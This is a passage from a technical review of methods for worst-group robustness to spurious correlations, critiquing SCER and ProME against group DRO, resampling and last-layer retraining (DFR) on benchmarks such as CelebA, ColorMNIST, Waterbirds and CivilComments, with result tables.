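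In SCER's ablation on CelebA, the score without either added term, 89.0%, was probably copied from the published group DRO result, because the two match down to the standard deviation. SCER reached 91.0% or 91.1% with only one of the terms and 91.4% with both. Some of the gain over 89.0% could therefore come from other differences in training rather than from the added terms.

The ColorMNIST results are better evidence because the paper's team also trained the competing methods. Each column shows a different strength of colour correlation in the training data. In the last column, one of the four groups has no training examples.

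| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | One group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSample | 72.2 ± 0.3 | 70.8 ± 1.6 | 70.7 ± 0.5 | 45.4 ± 10.0 | 16.3 ± 13.0 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 ± 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 0.2 | 38.7 ± 0.8 | 44.1 ± 6.2 |
| SCER | 73.6 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.1 | 72.8 ± 0.3 | 56.0 ± 2.2 | 59.6 ± 1.0 |

Equal sampling stays within two points of group DRO up to a 95% correlation, but group DRO is far ahead when a group is missing. In that experiment, one colour occurs only with one class, so colour alone identifies that group and its loss falls quickly. Group DRO can then move weight to the other two groups, which share a colour and differ only in the digit. ReSample cannot adapt this way, which probably explains much of the gap. SCER's lead is large only at a 99% correlation and with the missing group, and both settings are more severe than any of the standard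 benchmarks.

DFR scored 67.3% at 80% correlation, about six points below the other methods, and the paper lists no DFR results for the harder settings. It says DFR fails completely when minority groups are absent from the training data. This claim is too strong, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained feature extractors without minority groups and still reached about 90% on Waterbirds and CelebA. The paper offers only feature plots and heat maps as evidence that SCER's features are better than ERM's. Refitting the last layer on SCER's features would test this.

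### Choosing features by their refitted accuracy

*ProME*, a four-step method from August 2026, refits the last layer using the same group labels as DFR. It has no group labels for the training set and uses those of the validation set for both fitting and selection.

1. Train the network briefly with ERM, classifying each example by the class whose average feature vector is closest in direction.
2. Split the training data in half by how much closer each example is to its own class than to the other. Examples that contradict the spurious correlation tend to fall in the lower half.
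3. Continue training with a penalty on differences between the halves, and save several versions of the network.
4. Refit the last layer of each version on group-balanced validation data and keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

The next table gives ProME's worst-group accuracy over three seeds and its lead, in percentage points, over published scores. The SUBG scores come from Idrissi and colleagues because *ProME* doesn't list that method.

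| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProME | 93.1 ± 0.3 | 89.3 ± 0.5 | 78.7 ± 0.2 |
| Lead over DFR | 0.2 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Lead over group DRO | 1.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| Lead over RWG | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Lead over SUBG | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.9 |

Nearly 90% of the average lead over DFR comes from CivilComments, and the paper's controls cast doubt on whether better features caused it. Four variants of the feature training differed by 10.0 points on CivilComments before refitting but by only 0.3 afterwards. On Waterbirds, they differed by 12.2 points before and 1.3 afterwards, and the variant without the penalty did as well as the full method. Most of the 8.6-point lead must therefore come from something all the variants share or from a difference from the published DFR experiments.

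Trying several versions of the network makes a larger difference on CelebA. Refitting a single saved version gave 86.9%, while choosing among several gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on how the researchers picked the candidates. That gain is larger than ProME's lead over DFR, which refits only one version. The validation data are also essential. When the researchers fitted the last layer to balanced training data instead, accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 73.8%.

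ProME outperformed DFR in only one direct test, again on ColorMNIST. Over ten seeds, ProME averaged 75.8% and DFR 70.9%, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Splitting the training data by ERM loss instead gave 74.1%, so most of ProME's lead doesn't depend on how it forms the halves.

### Newer and larger networks

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiments with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Retraining its last layer on ordinary and stylized images again raised shape bias and accuracy on corrupted photographs, but it did not help on ImageNet-R. On the same vision transformer, *$A^2$* (2026) compares DFR with a new method that acts on the input image to keep spurious features out of the representation. This comparison isn't independent, because the new method's developers ran it.

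No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare data balancing, last-layer retraining and group DRO on vision-language models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, on examples with spurious correlations, examples without them and a mixture of both, but it did not compare methods for balancing groups in these experiments. The direct comparisons on text described above used BERT, and their ranking of the three approaches may not hold for much larger language models.
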